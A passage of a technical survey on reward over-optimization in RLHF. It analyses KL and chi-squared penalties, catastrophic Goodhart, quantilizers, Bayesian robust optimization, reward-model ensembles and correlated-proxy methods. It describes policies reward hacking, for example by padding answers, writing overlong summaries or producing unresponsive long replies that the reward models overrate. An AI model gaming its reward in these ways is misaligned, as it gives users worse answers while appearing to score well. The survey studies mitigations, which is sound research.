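The adversary had to raise one reward to lower the other. This holds in general because the limit implies that the average of $\Delta$ under the reference policy is never above zero. The KL penalty therefore guards against rewards that rank responses wrongly. It does not guard against a reward model that overrates all of the reference policy's responses, although an error of the same size on every response would not change the choice of policy.

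A larger $\beta$ gives the adversary more freedom to change the reward. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the adversary can make any change that does not lower the reference policy's average reward. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, it loses the ability to lower any reward.

### Experiments and a dispute about entropy

Husain and colleagues tested whether regularization helps in practice when the training reward is wrong. They used Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that adds a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the agent's actions. In a simulated task where the agent swings a pendulum upright, they added about 5 points to the reward wherever the true reward was −5 or lower, which made bad positions look better than they were. They then scored the trained agents on the true reward over 1,000 episodes. Some entropy was better than none, but giving the bonus a weight of 1 made performance worse. They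 found the same pattern in a simulated running task, where they added about 3 points to rewards of zero or below and the largest weight, 2.5, hurt performance.

These results are encouraging, but they do not test the theorem closely. The experimenters designed the reward errors by hand instead of drawing them from the adversary's set. Entropy also helps agents explore, which could account for some of the gain.

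Brekelmans and colleagues showed what the adversary does in a small grid world. Their agent earned 5 points for reaching a pill and lost a point for each step into water. In the square next to the pill, the adversary lowered the reward for moving towards the pill and raised the reward for stepping towards the water, until the agent was indifferent between the two moves. Stronger regularization made the agent robust to larger changes but lowered the value of its objective. The example illustrates the duality but doesn't measure how well the agent would do under a mistaken reward.

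They also disagreed with an earlier analysis of entropy bonuses. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, had derived a similar limit on the adversary, but without the reference policy:

$$\sum_y e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\le1.$$

Every term in this sum is positive, so each must be at most 1, and the adversary can never lower a reward. In the two-response example, it would have to raise the rewards from 1 and 0 to 1.31 each. The policy is guaranteed at least 1.31 under every reward function in the set. However, the training reward is not in the set, and under it the policy earns only 0.73. Eysenbach and Levine also noticed that a larger entropy bonus makes the set smaller, which they called somewhat surprising.

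Brekelmans and colleagues traced both oddities to a missing constant. With $n$ responses and a uniform reference policy, entropy equals $\log n$ minus the KL divergence, so an entropy bonus and a KL penalty produce the same policy but different objective values. In the example, the difference is $\log 2$, or 0.69, the gap between 1.31 and 0.62. Restoring the uniform reference policy to the formula makes the set include the training reward and grow with regularization strength. Both calculations are correct for their own sets, but the one with the reference policy is more useful for alignment because developers need to know what happens when a response is worth less than its score.

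Eysenbach and Levine's own test of reward robustness has a related weakness. On four simulated control tasks, they scored policies by the worst-case reward, $r-\log\pi$, and only the entropy-trained policies did well. But the average of this score is the expected reward plus the entropy, which is what entropy training maximises. Their tests with altered environments are more informative. In a task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole, they searched for the most damaging shift in the hole's position. When the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the entropy-trained policy succeeded. This is evidence of robustness to a changed environment, but it is little evidence of robustness to a mistaken reward.

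### What the penalty leaves out

The adversary's set depends only on $\beta$ and $\pi_0$. Neither contains any information about where the reward model is likely to be wrong.

The penalty therefore does not depend on how much the ten reward estimates in the earlier example disagree. If the reference policy gives the disputed and the unanimous response equally often and $\beta=1$, the KL-penalised policy still gives the disputed one 55 per cent of the time. Collecting more labels would change this only if it changed the mean scores.

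For the best policy, the adversary's reduction is $\Delta(y)=\hat r(y)-V$, where $V$ is the value of the penalised objective (0.62 in the two-response case). Two responses with the same proxy reward therefore lose the same amount, even if one closely resembles thousands of training comparisons and the other resembles none. The KL penalty discourages large changes from the reference policy, but among responses that are equally likely under that policy, the best policy always favours the one with the higher proxy reward. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that their penalised runs moved along the same over-optimization curve as unpenalised runs but stopped earlier.

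The adversary can take more reward from a response that is rarer under the reference policy. The limit allows it to take at most $\beta\log(1/\pi_0(y))$ from a single response, which is $0.69\beta$ for a response that the reference policy gives half the time and $13.8\beta$ for one that it gives once in a million times. Rarity is only a rough guide to unfamiliarity, though, because the reward model may score an unusual response accurately, and labellers may consistently miss a flaw in a common one.

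In principle, developers could start from the errors they fear and look for a regularized objective that guards against them. Eysenbach and Levine prove that for any set of reward functions, entropy-regularized training on some reward yields a robust policy. However, their proof sets that reward to the logarithm of the robust policy's probabilities, so constructing the reward requires already knowing the policy.

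### Rare responses with enormous errors

The inequality used to prove the duality also shows what happens when the reward model's errors exceed the adversary's limit. Put the actual error, $\hat r-r^*$, in place of $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r^*]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)-\beta\log M,\qquad M=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{(\hat r-r^*)/\beta}\big].$$

If $M$ is a little above 1, the guarantee weakens a little. If $M$ is infinite, there is no guarantee at all.

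Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. For any heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite mean, some policies have arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. The proof constructs such policies by moving a small amount of probability to the responses with the most extreme scores.

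Suppose that, under the reference policy, a response's proxy reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ for every $t\ge1$. The mean proxy reward is then 1.5. Suppose a new policy raises the combined probability of all responses scoring above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. These responses score 15,000 on average, so the mean rises to 16.5, yet the KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.02. If the proxy rewards followed a normal distribution with the same variance, the same divergence could raise the mean by at most 0.17. A policy that instead raises the combined probability of responses scoring above a million to one in 100,000 achieves the same gain in proxy reward at a divergence of 0.0003.

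The model would still answer almost every prompt as before. If the true reward is light-tailed, meaning extreme values are exponentially rare, such a policy is no better than the reference policy in the limit, however high its proxy reward gets. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the penalised objective has no maximum for any $\beta$, so the outcome depends on the training process. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both grow, which might still improve the true reward. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence at a fixed value. They argue informally that if a policy already gets a large proxy reward from a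 few extreme responses, making those responses more extreme then raises the proxy reward more than keeping the rest good. A model that writes texts of limited length has finitely many responses, so its rewards cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, but they can behave as if they were over the range that matters.

Under different conditions, the KL penalty works. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the true reward without limit. (They also assume that the proxy reward varies continuously.)

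Tests on two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, suggest that real reward models are light-tailed. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly like a bell curve, though its scores for random strings of text were ambiguous. The best string found in a search for unusually high scores was so improbable under the chat model that producing it one time in a hundred would require a KL divergence of about 13, and would raise the mean proxy reward by less than 0.03. But the search covered only a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, and two small models from 2024 or earlier are weak evidence about later ones.

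If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails are probably not the cause of the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on the true reward. They give an example in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy equals the true reward, except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where the proxy also has normally distributed noise with a variance of 4. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive noise. As the selection threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected responses tends to 1 instead of growing without limit, so light tails alone don't ensure that selecting for higher proxy scores keeps raising the true reward. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but the selected responses are concentrated near the top of the noisy range.)

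One remedy for heavy tails is to bound the proxy reward, for example by clipping extreme scores. This works well when very high scores are mostly errors. However, a trading agent rewarded on clipped profits would have no incentive to keep a loss from becoming ruinous once it passed the clipping point.

### Two stricter limits

Another remedy is to replace the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. Let $w=\pi/\pi_0$ be the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. The KL penalty is the average of $\log w$ under $\pi$, so even a huge ratio adds little to it if the response stays rare. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[(w-1)^2]$, grows with the square of the ratio. The policy above, which raises the probability of an event from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, has a KL divergence of 0.02 and a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

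Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, used this divergence in χPO, or chi-squared preference optimization, after showing that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting. (Occupancy-regularized policy optimization, or ORPO, also relies on a chi-squared penalty.) χPO changes one line of DPO. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence, repeating the derivation of DPO gives

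$$r(x,y)=\beta\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big)+\text{a term that depends only on }x.$$

So the logarithm of the probability ratio in the DPO loss becomes the ratio plus its logarithm. When the ratio is large, it now grows roughly in proportion to the reward, whereas under DPO it grows exponentially. For example, suppose the reference policy gives one response 0.1 per cent of the time, the reward for that response is 10 points above all the others, and $\beta=1$. With the KL penalty alone, the trained policy gives this response 96 per cent of the time. With the combined penalty, it does so 0.9 per cent of the time. The combined penalty therefore keeps the policy from giving a bad response almost every time if the 10 points are an error, but it gives up about 9.5 points of expected reward if they are real.

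With a chi-squared penalty, developers can also use the reward error they measure on the reference policy's responses to bound the error after training. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the reward error under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ times its root-mean-square size under the reference policy. If the root-mean-square error is 0.2 and $\chi^2=3$, the average error after training is at most 0.4. The bound requires only a finite mean-square error, so it covers the heavy-tailed example above but fails when the tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite.

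Huang and colleagues prove that χPO reduces over-optimization under a condition called single-policy concentrability. Roughly, the number of comparisons needed depends on how well the data cover one good policy that developers want to match, rather than every policy training might reach. The guarantee covers errors caused by limited data, so it doesn't protect against labellers who consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones. With such labellers, more comparisons will only train the model to sound more confident.

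Jessica Taylor's quantilizer sets a stricter limit still. It ranks the responses of a base policy by proxy reward and samples from the best fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities. No response becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb E_\pi[c]=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[w\,c]\le\frac1q\,\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[c].$$

If the base policy recommends a fatal dose once in a million answers, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ does so at most once in 10,000. Developers do not need to know what the harm is or how it relates to the proxy reward, and heavy tails do not matter as long as the expected harm is finite.

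The guarantee depends on how safe the base policy is. If that policy gives a harmful answer one time in a hundred, the same quantilizer could give one every time. The factors also multiply across the steps of a longer task. An agent that quantilizes each of ten steps with $q=0.5$ could raise the expected harm of the whole task about a thousandfold.

Limiting harm does not ensure any benefit either. Best-of-$n$ sampling obeys the same bound with $n$ in place of $1/q$, since it makes no response more than $n$ times as likely, yet Gao and colleagues observed over-optimization under that method too. Kwa and colleagues studied selection above a proxy threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. They proved that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the selected responses approaches the base policy's average as the threshold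 rises. Under these conditions, a quantilizer with a very small $q$ would choose responses almost entirely for their errors.

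## What happens when training uses the worst of several plausible reward models?

The KL penalty contains no information about where the proxy reward is likely to be wrong. To get this information, developers can estimate a posterior over reward functions, which is a probability distribution updated on their evidence about the true reward. Training can then discourage behaviour that scores badly under reward functions the evidence has not ruled out.

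### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) start from a reward that a designer wrote by hand. They assume she chose it because it leads to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind, so it is good evidence about what she wants there but poor evidence about what she wants elsewhere.

In their model, the reward for a route is $w\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ counts features such as steps on grass and $w$ gives each feature a weight. Let $\phi(\hat w)$ be the average counts when an agent maximises the written weights $\hat w$ in the training environment. A designer with true weights $w^*$ writes $\hat w$ with a probability proportional to $e^{k\,w^*\cdot\phi(\hat w)}$, where a larger $k$ means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives

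$$\Pr(w\mid\hat w)\ \propto\ \frac{e^{k\,w\cdot\phi(\hat w)}}{\sum_{w'}e^{k\,w\cdot\phi(w')}}\,\Pr(w),$$

where $w'$ runs over all the rewards she could have written. Suppose the training environment contains no lava. The lava count is then zero whatever she writes, so the lava weight drops out of the fraction. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the agent knows no more about lava after reading the reward than it did before, even though the written reward gives lava a definite value.

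Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Their agent sampled reward weights from the posterior and took the route with the best worst-case reward across those samples. It entered lava in fewer runs than an agent that maximised the written reward. In another version, two sensors agreed on all the training terrain, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The cautious agent went to the target that both sensors recognised.

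A harder version replaced the lava indicator with 50 noisy measurements of each square. The cautious agent still avoided lava when the written reward was a linear function of the measurements. Both agents did much worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

The planner did better when it took the worst case separately for each step than when it took one worst case for the whole route. With a single worst case, it needed one sampled reward function that gave low rewards to every kind of terrain at once, and a small sample might not contain one. The results also depended on where each reward function's zero point was set. Adding a constant to one function doesn't change how it ranks behaviours, but it can change which function gives the lowest value. It worked best to have every function assign zero to average training behaviour.

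Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a cautious agent would also avoid good things the designer never mentioned, such as a giant pot of gold. Their method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and it assumes that designers' mistakes are random rather than systematic.

### Mixing the average with the bad cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let developers choose how cautious to be. Their method, BROIL, maximises

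$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_R\big[J_R(\pi)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[J_R(\pi)\big],$$

where $J_R(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return if $R$ is the true reward function. At $\lambda=1$ the agent maximises its return under the mean reward. At $\lambda=0$ it considers only the reward functions under which it does worst. Developers can also replace $J_R(\pi)$ with the policy's lead over a human demonstrator under the same reward function.

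A linear program can solve this problem exactly in a small environment. The program represents a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, and the policy's return is a linear function of those frequencies. The formula for CVaR adds one variable and some linear constraints. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

In one example, a factory must decide when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Waiting is cheaper on average but has a small chance of being very expensive. With 2,000 sampled cost functions and CVaR over the worst 1 per cent, the policy for $\lambda=1$ never replaced anything. The policy for $\lambda=0$ always replaced parts in the oldest of four stages and sometimes replaced them in the second and third. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ slightly lowered expected return but greatly reduced losses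 in the tail.

In another example, the agent was given a single demonstration that crossed white squares and avoided red ones but covered only part of the map. Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with LPAL, a maximin method, and with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a risk-neutral one. Both baselines aim to match the demonstrator's feature counts, which made their behaviour erratic. LPAL avoided red squares but did not always reach the exit quickly, while the risk-neutral method sometimes crossed red squares and sometimes moved away from the exit. BROIL did better than both on expected return and on CVaR. But both scores were calculated on the same sampled reward functions that BROIL had optimised, so its advantage was almost guaranteed. The comparison therefore illustrates the trade-off but does not test the methods against a true reward.

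In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) tested PG-BROIL, a method that handles continuous movement and unknown dynamics. At each training step, PG-BROIL runs the current policy, scores the resulting trajectories under every sampled reward function, and gives more weight in the next update to the functions under which the policy does worst. With $\lambda=0.8$ and a tail of 5 per cent, each function in the tail is weighted at 4.8 times its probability, and each of the others at 0.8 times its probability. The extra scoring takes computation but no new trajectories.

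In a simulated task called TrashBot, a robot had to learn from three pairwise comparisons that it should collect rubbish and avoid a grey border. In Reacher, a robot arm had to reach a target, and no demonstration had entered one region of the tabletop. The results table compares PG-BROIL with training on the single best-fitting reward function and with training on the mean of the same posterior.

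| Average per episode | Best-fitting reward | Mean reward | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: rubbish collected | 2.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot: steps in the grey border | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reacher: steps at the target | 16.8 | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Reacher: steps in the unfamiliar region | 28.4 | 13.5 | 1.7 |

The fairest comparison is between PG-BROIL and training on the mean reward, because both methods used the same posterior. On TrashBot, being in the white area earned about as much mean reward as collecting rubbish, so the robot had little reason to collect any. Many sampled reward functions gave the white area a negative value, so a robot that also had to do well under those functions could not just stay there. PG-BROIL also scored 23.9 on the Atari game Boxing, where no other method scored above 1.7.

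Javed and colleagues reported TrashBot and Boxing results for the best value of $\lambda$, so those figures show how the method performs when $\lambda$ is well chosen. The Reacher results varied widely between episodes, and avoiding the unfamiliar region was counted as success, which would be wrong if the region held something useful. In a navigation task, training with full pessimism ($\lambda=0$) led to a lower expected return than $\lambda=0.2$ and even a lower CVaR, the quantity it was supposed to maximise. Javed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

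### Ensembles of reward models

The reward functions in these experiments have only a few weights, but a language model's reward model has millions or billions, and developers cannot compute an exact posterior over them. Instead, they commonly train several reward models separately, called an ensemble, and use the models' disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores. Mean aggregation averages them. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score for each response. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts $c$ times the variance of the scores from their mean. In the earlier example with ten estimates, the disputed response scores higher than the unanimous one under mean aggregation, but lower under worst-case optimization and under uncertainty-weighted optimization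 with $c=0.5$.

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, and in half of the experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human labellers. They then trained five proxy models on the same data, varying only the order of the data and the random starting values of the final layer. Each proxy had 44 million parameters in the main runs, and the policy had 1.4 billion.

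In best-of-$n$ sampling up to $n=12{,}500$, taking the minimum reward or penalizing variance led to no over-optimization. Taking the mean avoided it with clean labels but not with noisy ones. All three rules raised the final gold score above the average for single reward models, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. Pessimism cannot explain all of the gains, because the plain average also improved the score. Averaging five models removes some of their individual errors even without a penalty.

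Pessimism mattered more in reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF. Without a KL penalty, using the minimum score or penalising variance reduced over-optimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, the variance of the five scores grew about 2.5 times while PPO maximised their mean, but only by about 20 per cent under the variance penalty. Training on the mean evidently led the policy towards responses that only some of the models scored too highly.

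These results support pessimism only against errors that the reward models don't share. The gold model had no systematic bias and the flipped labels were random, so the five proxies were unlikely to err in the same direction.

### Errors that the members share

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined ensembles trained on human preferences, where shared errors are more likely. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries faithful to their source.

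The 25 models were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. The largest ones averaged 71.4 per cent on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. This happened at every model size, for both Reddit summaries and the assistant task. Models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same responses. RLHF increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was small.

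Eisenstein and colleagues then combined the models in groups of five. Groups with different pretraining generalised better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. Coste and colleagues used the weaker kind of group, in which all five members started from the same pretrained model.

Even the more varied groups of reward models did not eliminate reward hacking. Policies trained to be factual wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats. In one case, every reward model in the group gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the question.

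A short calculation shows how misleading such agreement can be. Suppose each member's error has variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. For $K$ members,

$$\text{squared error of the mean score}=s^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big),\qquad \text{expected variance of the scores}=s^2(1-\rho).$$

If five members make independent errors, the variance of their scores is five times the squared error of their mean, which is large enough to reveal the error. If the correlation is 0.8, the variance falls to $0.2s^2$ while the squared error of the mean rises to $0.84s^2$. The members agree closely because they share most of their error. Adding more members barely helps, because the squared error of the mean cannot fall below $0.8s^2$.

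No rule for combining the scores can correct an error that all the reward models share. If every reward model in the ensemble overrates a response by the same amount, the mean, the minimum and the KL-robust score all rise by that amount, and the variance does not change.

The minimum also depends on each reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary because comparisons fix only the differences between rewards. Suppose one model scores two responses at 3 and 1, and a second model scores them at 0 and 1. Under the minimum, the second response wins by 1 to 0. If the second model adds 10 to both its scores, its preferences stay the same, but the first response now wins by 3 to 1. This is the same zero-point problem as in Lavaland. To address it, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. Even with that correction, they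 found that the minimum did worse than the mean, the median, and the mean minus one standard deviation.

Ensembles also use a lot of memory and computation, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites as a reason to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Having the members share most of one network reduces these demands but probably makes shared errors more common. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a comparison in which members with their own small trainable add-ons throughout the network (LoRA) prevented reward hacking better than members that differed only in a final linear layer. Developers can also average the members' parameters into one model, but they then lose the disagreement between members that pessimistic training relies on.

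*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses a shared network with several scoring heads. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the main, or nominal, reward. The training objective is $\lambda$ times the return under the nominal reward plus $1-\lambda$ times the lowest return under any reward function in the set. This is the same form as BROIL's objective, with a minimum in place of CVaR. As written, the minimum uses one reward function for the whole policy, whereas the minimum of Coste and colleagues can come from a different model for each response.

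Yan and colleagues first tried the objective in a toy problem with eight prompts, eight responses and one correct response per prompt. A perfect annotator compared each correct response with two random wrong ones, so the data contained no direct comparison with most of the wrong responses. A policy trained on a single reward model fell well short of the optimum. With three more reward models, trained from different seeds, and $\lambda=0.4$, training found the optimal policy. This is a favourable case for an ensemble, because reward models trained from different seeds can give different scores to responses that the data don't cover.

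They also report better results than standard RLHF on several language model benchmarks, and more stable training over long runs. They defend pessimism by arguing that underestimating rewards does less harm in the long run than overestimating them. That is plausible, since training produces more and more of whatever the reward model overrates. But the reward model's heads all use the same features, so an error in those features would affect every head. And because the most confident head supplies the nominal reward, a head that is confident and wrong could dominate.

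### One formula behind three rules

Hahami and colleagues argue that the three rules differ only in what they assume about the reward's distribution. Each rule is a special case or an approximation of their KL-robust effective reward, in which $\eta$ sets the KL penalty on the adversary.

| Rule | Setting in the KL formula | Assumption | Disputed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\eta\to\infty$ | The estimated probabilities are right | 1.4 |
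| Minimum | $\eta\to0$ | Any estimate might be the true reward, however improbable | −1 |
| Mean minus $c$ times the variance | $c=1/(2\eta)$ | The estimates follow a bell curve | 0.68 at $c=0.5$ |

They use the table's logic to explain earlier results. They suggest that the minimum can underperform because it ignores all but the lowest score. They also take the success of the variance penalty as a sign that the scores of real ensembles are roughly symmetric with a single peak. That inference is weak because Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of $c$ worked well, and that the minimum, which assumes no bell curve, worked about as well in best-of-$n$ sampling. If such different rules succeed, their success is little evidence about the shape of the distribution.

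Hahami and colleagues also propose a default value for $c$. For simplicity, they set the coefficient of the adversary's penalty equal to $\beta$, the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty. This gives $c=1/(2\beta)$ and leaves developers with one less number to tune, though they acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, the KL penalty of 0.01 would imply $c=50$, but they used 0.5 for best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.1 in the PPO runs where they tracked the variance. With $c=50$, the disputed response would score about −71, although no model scores it below −1. Developers who follow the default with a small KL penalty would therefore need the exact formula, which at that setting gives almost the same result as taking the minimum.

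Hahami and colleagues present theory and an illustration, and train no policies. The formula shows what each rule assumes, but experiments are needed to test whether those assumptions hold for real reward models.

### Does calibration matter more than the rule?

According to Hahami and colleagues, pessimism is useful only if the uncertainty estimate is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often and how far the reward model is wrong. They suspect that standard training makes calibration worse, because it gives the same label to a preference held with 51 per cent confidence and one held with 99 per cent. They recommend training on the labellers' degree of confidence instead.

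This could mean that the quality of the uncertainty estimates matters more than the choice of rule. Pessimism most needs estimates that are larger for the responses on which the reward model makes larger errors. Badly calibrated estimates can still have this property. If every reported variance is a quarter of the true one, developers can correct the variance penalty completely by making $c$ four times as large. Estimates can also be calibrated on average without having it. If a reward model reports the same 90 per cent margin of error for every response, and the true reward falls within that margin 90 per cent of the time, the penalty lowers every score equally and changes no decision.

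The quality of an ensemble's uncertainty estimates seems to affect results, and so does the rule for combining its members' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results by changing how the reward models differed, and their policies exploited errors that all the models shared. In the noisy experiments of Coste and colleagues, training on the mean score of five reward models led to over-optimization, but training on their minimum score did not. None of the experiments described here varied the quality of the uncertainty estimates and the combining rule separately, so they don't show which matters more.

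Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, focus on the quality of the estimates. Their reward model predicts quantiles of the rating a response would get, which divide the possible ratings into equally probable bands. They use held-out data to find how many neighbouring bands are needed to cover 90 per cent of the actual ratings. The combined width of that many bands then measures the uncertainty about each new response's rating.

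Pan and colleagues apply this measure to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores several responses to a prompt and compares each with the group's average. In their example, four responses answer a request for a brief tip. A good, short response scores 8 and a padded one scores 20, which pulls the average up to 9. GRPO divides each response's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, so the good response gets −0.15 and the padded one gets +1.66. Training would discourage the good response and strongly encourage the padded one. They shrink each of these values according to how uncertain the score is, so a score of 20 has almost no effect if it is very uncertain.

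This method moves uncertain values towards zero, whether they are positive or negative, so it differs from worst-case training, which always lowers them. It also leaves the group's average at 9, so the good response still gets a negative value. The formula divides the full width of the interval by a number meant for half the width, so for a normal distribution the estimated noise is twice as large as it should be.

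Pan and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates on three sets of rated responses. For each method, they kept the half of the responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how well the method's scores predicted the ratings. Their model accounted for 54, 79 and 98.5 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 40, 63 and 88 per cent for ensembles. A model without uncertainty estimates, tested on random halves, accounted for 36, 56 and 85 per cent. The methods differed in both their scores and the halves they were tested on, so the gaps reflect better scores and possibly easier cases as well as better uncertainty estimates.

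Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they report tests only of the reward model and leave broader tests of policy training to future work. Their guarantee that the intervals cover 90 per cent of ratings holds only if new responses resemble the held-out ones. Policy training changes the responses, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift could make the intervals unreliable.

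## What if the true reward could be anything that fits the evidence?

An ensemble only accounts for reward functions that its members represent. Developers can instead define the ambiguity set as every reward function that fits the evidence well enough, whether or not anyone has trained a model of it. They can judge fit, for example, by how closely a reward function tracks the proxy on familiar behaviour or how well it explains the preference data.

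### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) asked what makes a proxy reward reasonable. A definition of reward hacking has to require a reasonable proxy, because an agent trained on the exact opposite of the true reward would also behave badly, but few people would call that hacking. Earlier definitions of a reasonable proxy were too narrow. One accepted a proxy only if it equaled the true reward up to scaling. Another required the two rewards to differ by no more than a fixed amount everywhere, but real proxies can be off by any amount in some situations.

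Designers usually choose a score that tracks their goal under the typical behaviour they imagine. For example, in a traffic simulation where a few self-driving cars help regulate a stream of human drivers, the goal is short commutes. Average speed is a sensible proxy because, in ordinary driving, commutes are shorter when traffic moves faster.

To make this precise, Laidlaw and colleagues use the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. For a chatbot that answers one prompt, the state is the prompt and the action is the response. Write $\mu_0$ for the occupancy measure of the reference policy, and rescale both rewards to have mean zero and standard deviation one under it. The proxy is then a correlated proxy, with coefficient $c>0$, if

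$$\mathbb E_{\mu_0}\big[\hat r\,r^*\big]=c.$$

The proxy and true rewards may differ without limit in places that the reference policy never visits. Reward hacking occurs when training on a correlated proxy leaves the policy with less true reward than the reference policy.

### Occupancy-regularized policy optimization

The remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), a method from an earlier workshop paper by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2023), *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*. In rescaled units, with $\chi^2$ for the chi-squared divergence of $\mu_\pi$ from $\mu_0$, it maximises

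$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

This objective leads to a lower bound on the true reward. Split the proxy into $\hat r=c\,r^*+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,u$, where $u$ has mean zero and standard deviation one and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy's average of $u$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Therefore

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r^*]\ \ge\ \frac1c\Big(\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\Big).$$

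The reference policy scores zero in these units, so a positive right-hand side guarantees an improvement on it.

ORPO penalises changes in the states the agent visits, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only the actions chosen in each state. An agent that takes one different action at the start may spend the rest of the run in unfamiliar states. A chatbot that gives one response per prompt has no later states to visit, so the relevant change there is from KL to chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues report that in their many-step simulated control tasks, penalising changes in the states visited led to higher true reward than penalising changes in actions. The chi-squared version was also less sensitive to the strength of the penalty than the KL version, and it often reached a higher true reward.

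### The worst correlated reward

ORPO still maximises a single proxy, with a penalty. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead train against an ambiguity set containing every reward function that has mean zero and standard deviation one under the reference policy and a correlation of exactly $c$ with the proxy. The adversary must pick one reward function from this set for the entire policy.

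The difficulty is that the policy's return is an average under $\mu_\pi$, while the conditions on the reward are averages under $\mu_0$. A change of measure brings them together. With $w=\mu_\pi/\mu_0$, the return under any reward $R$ is

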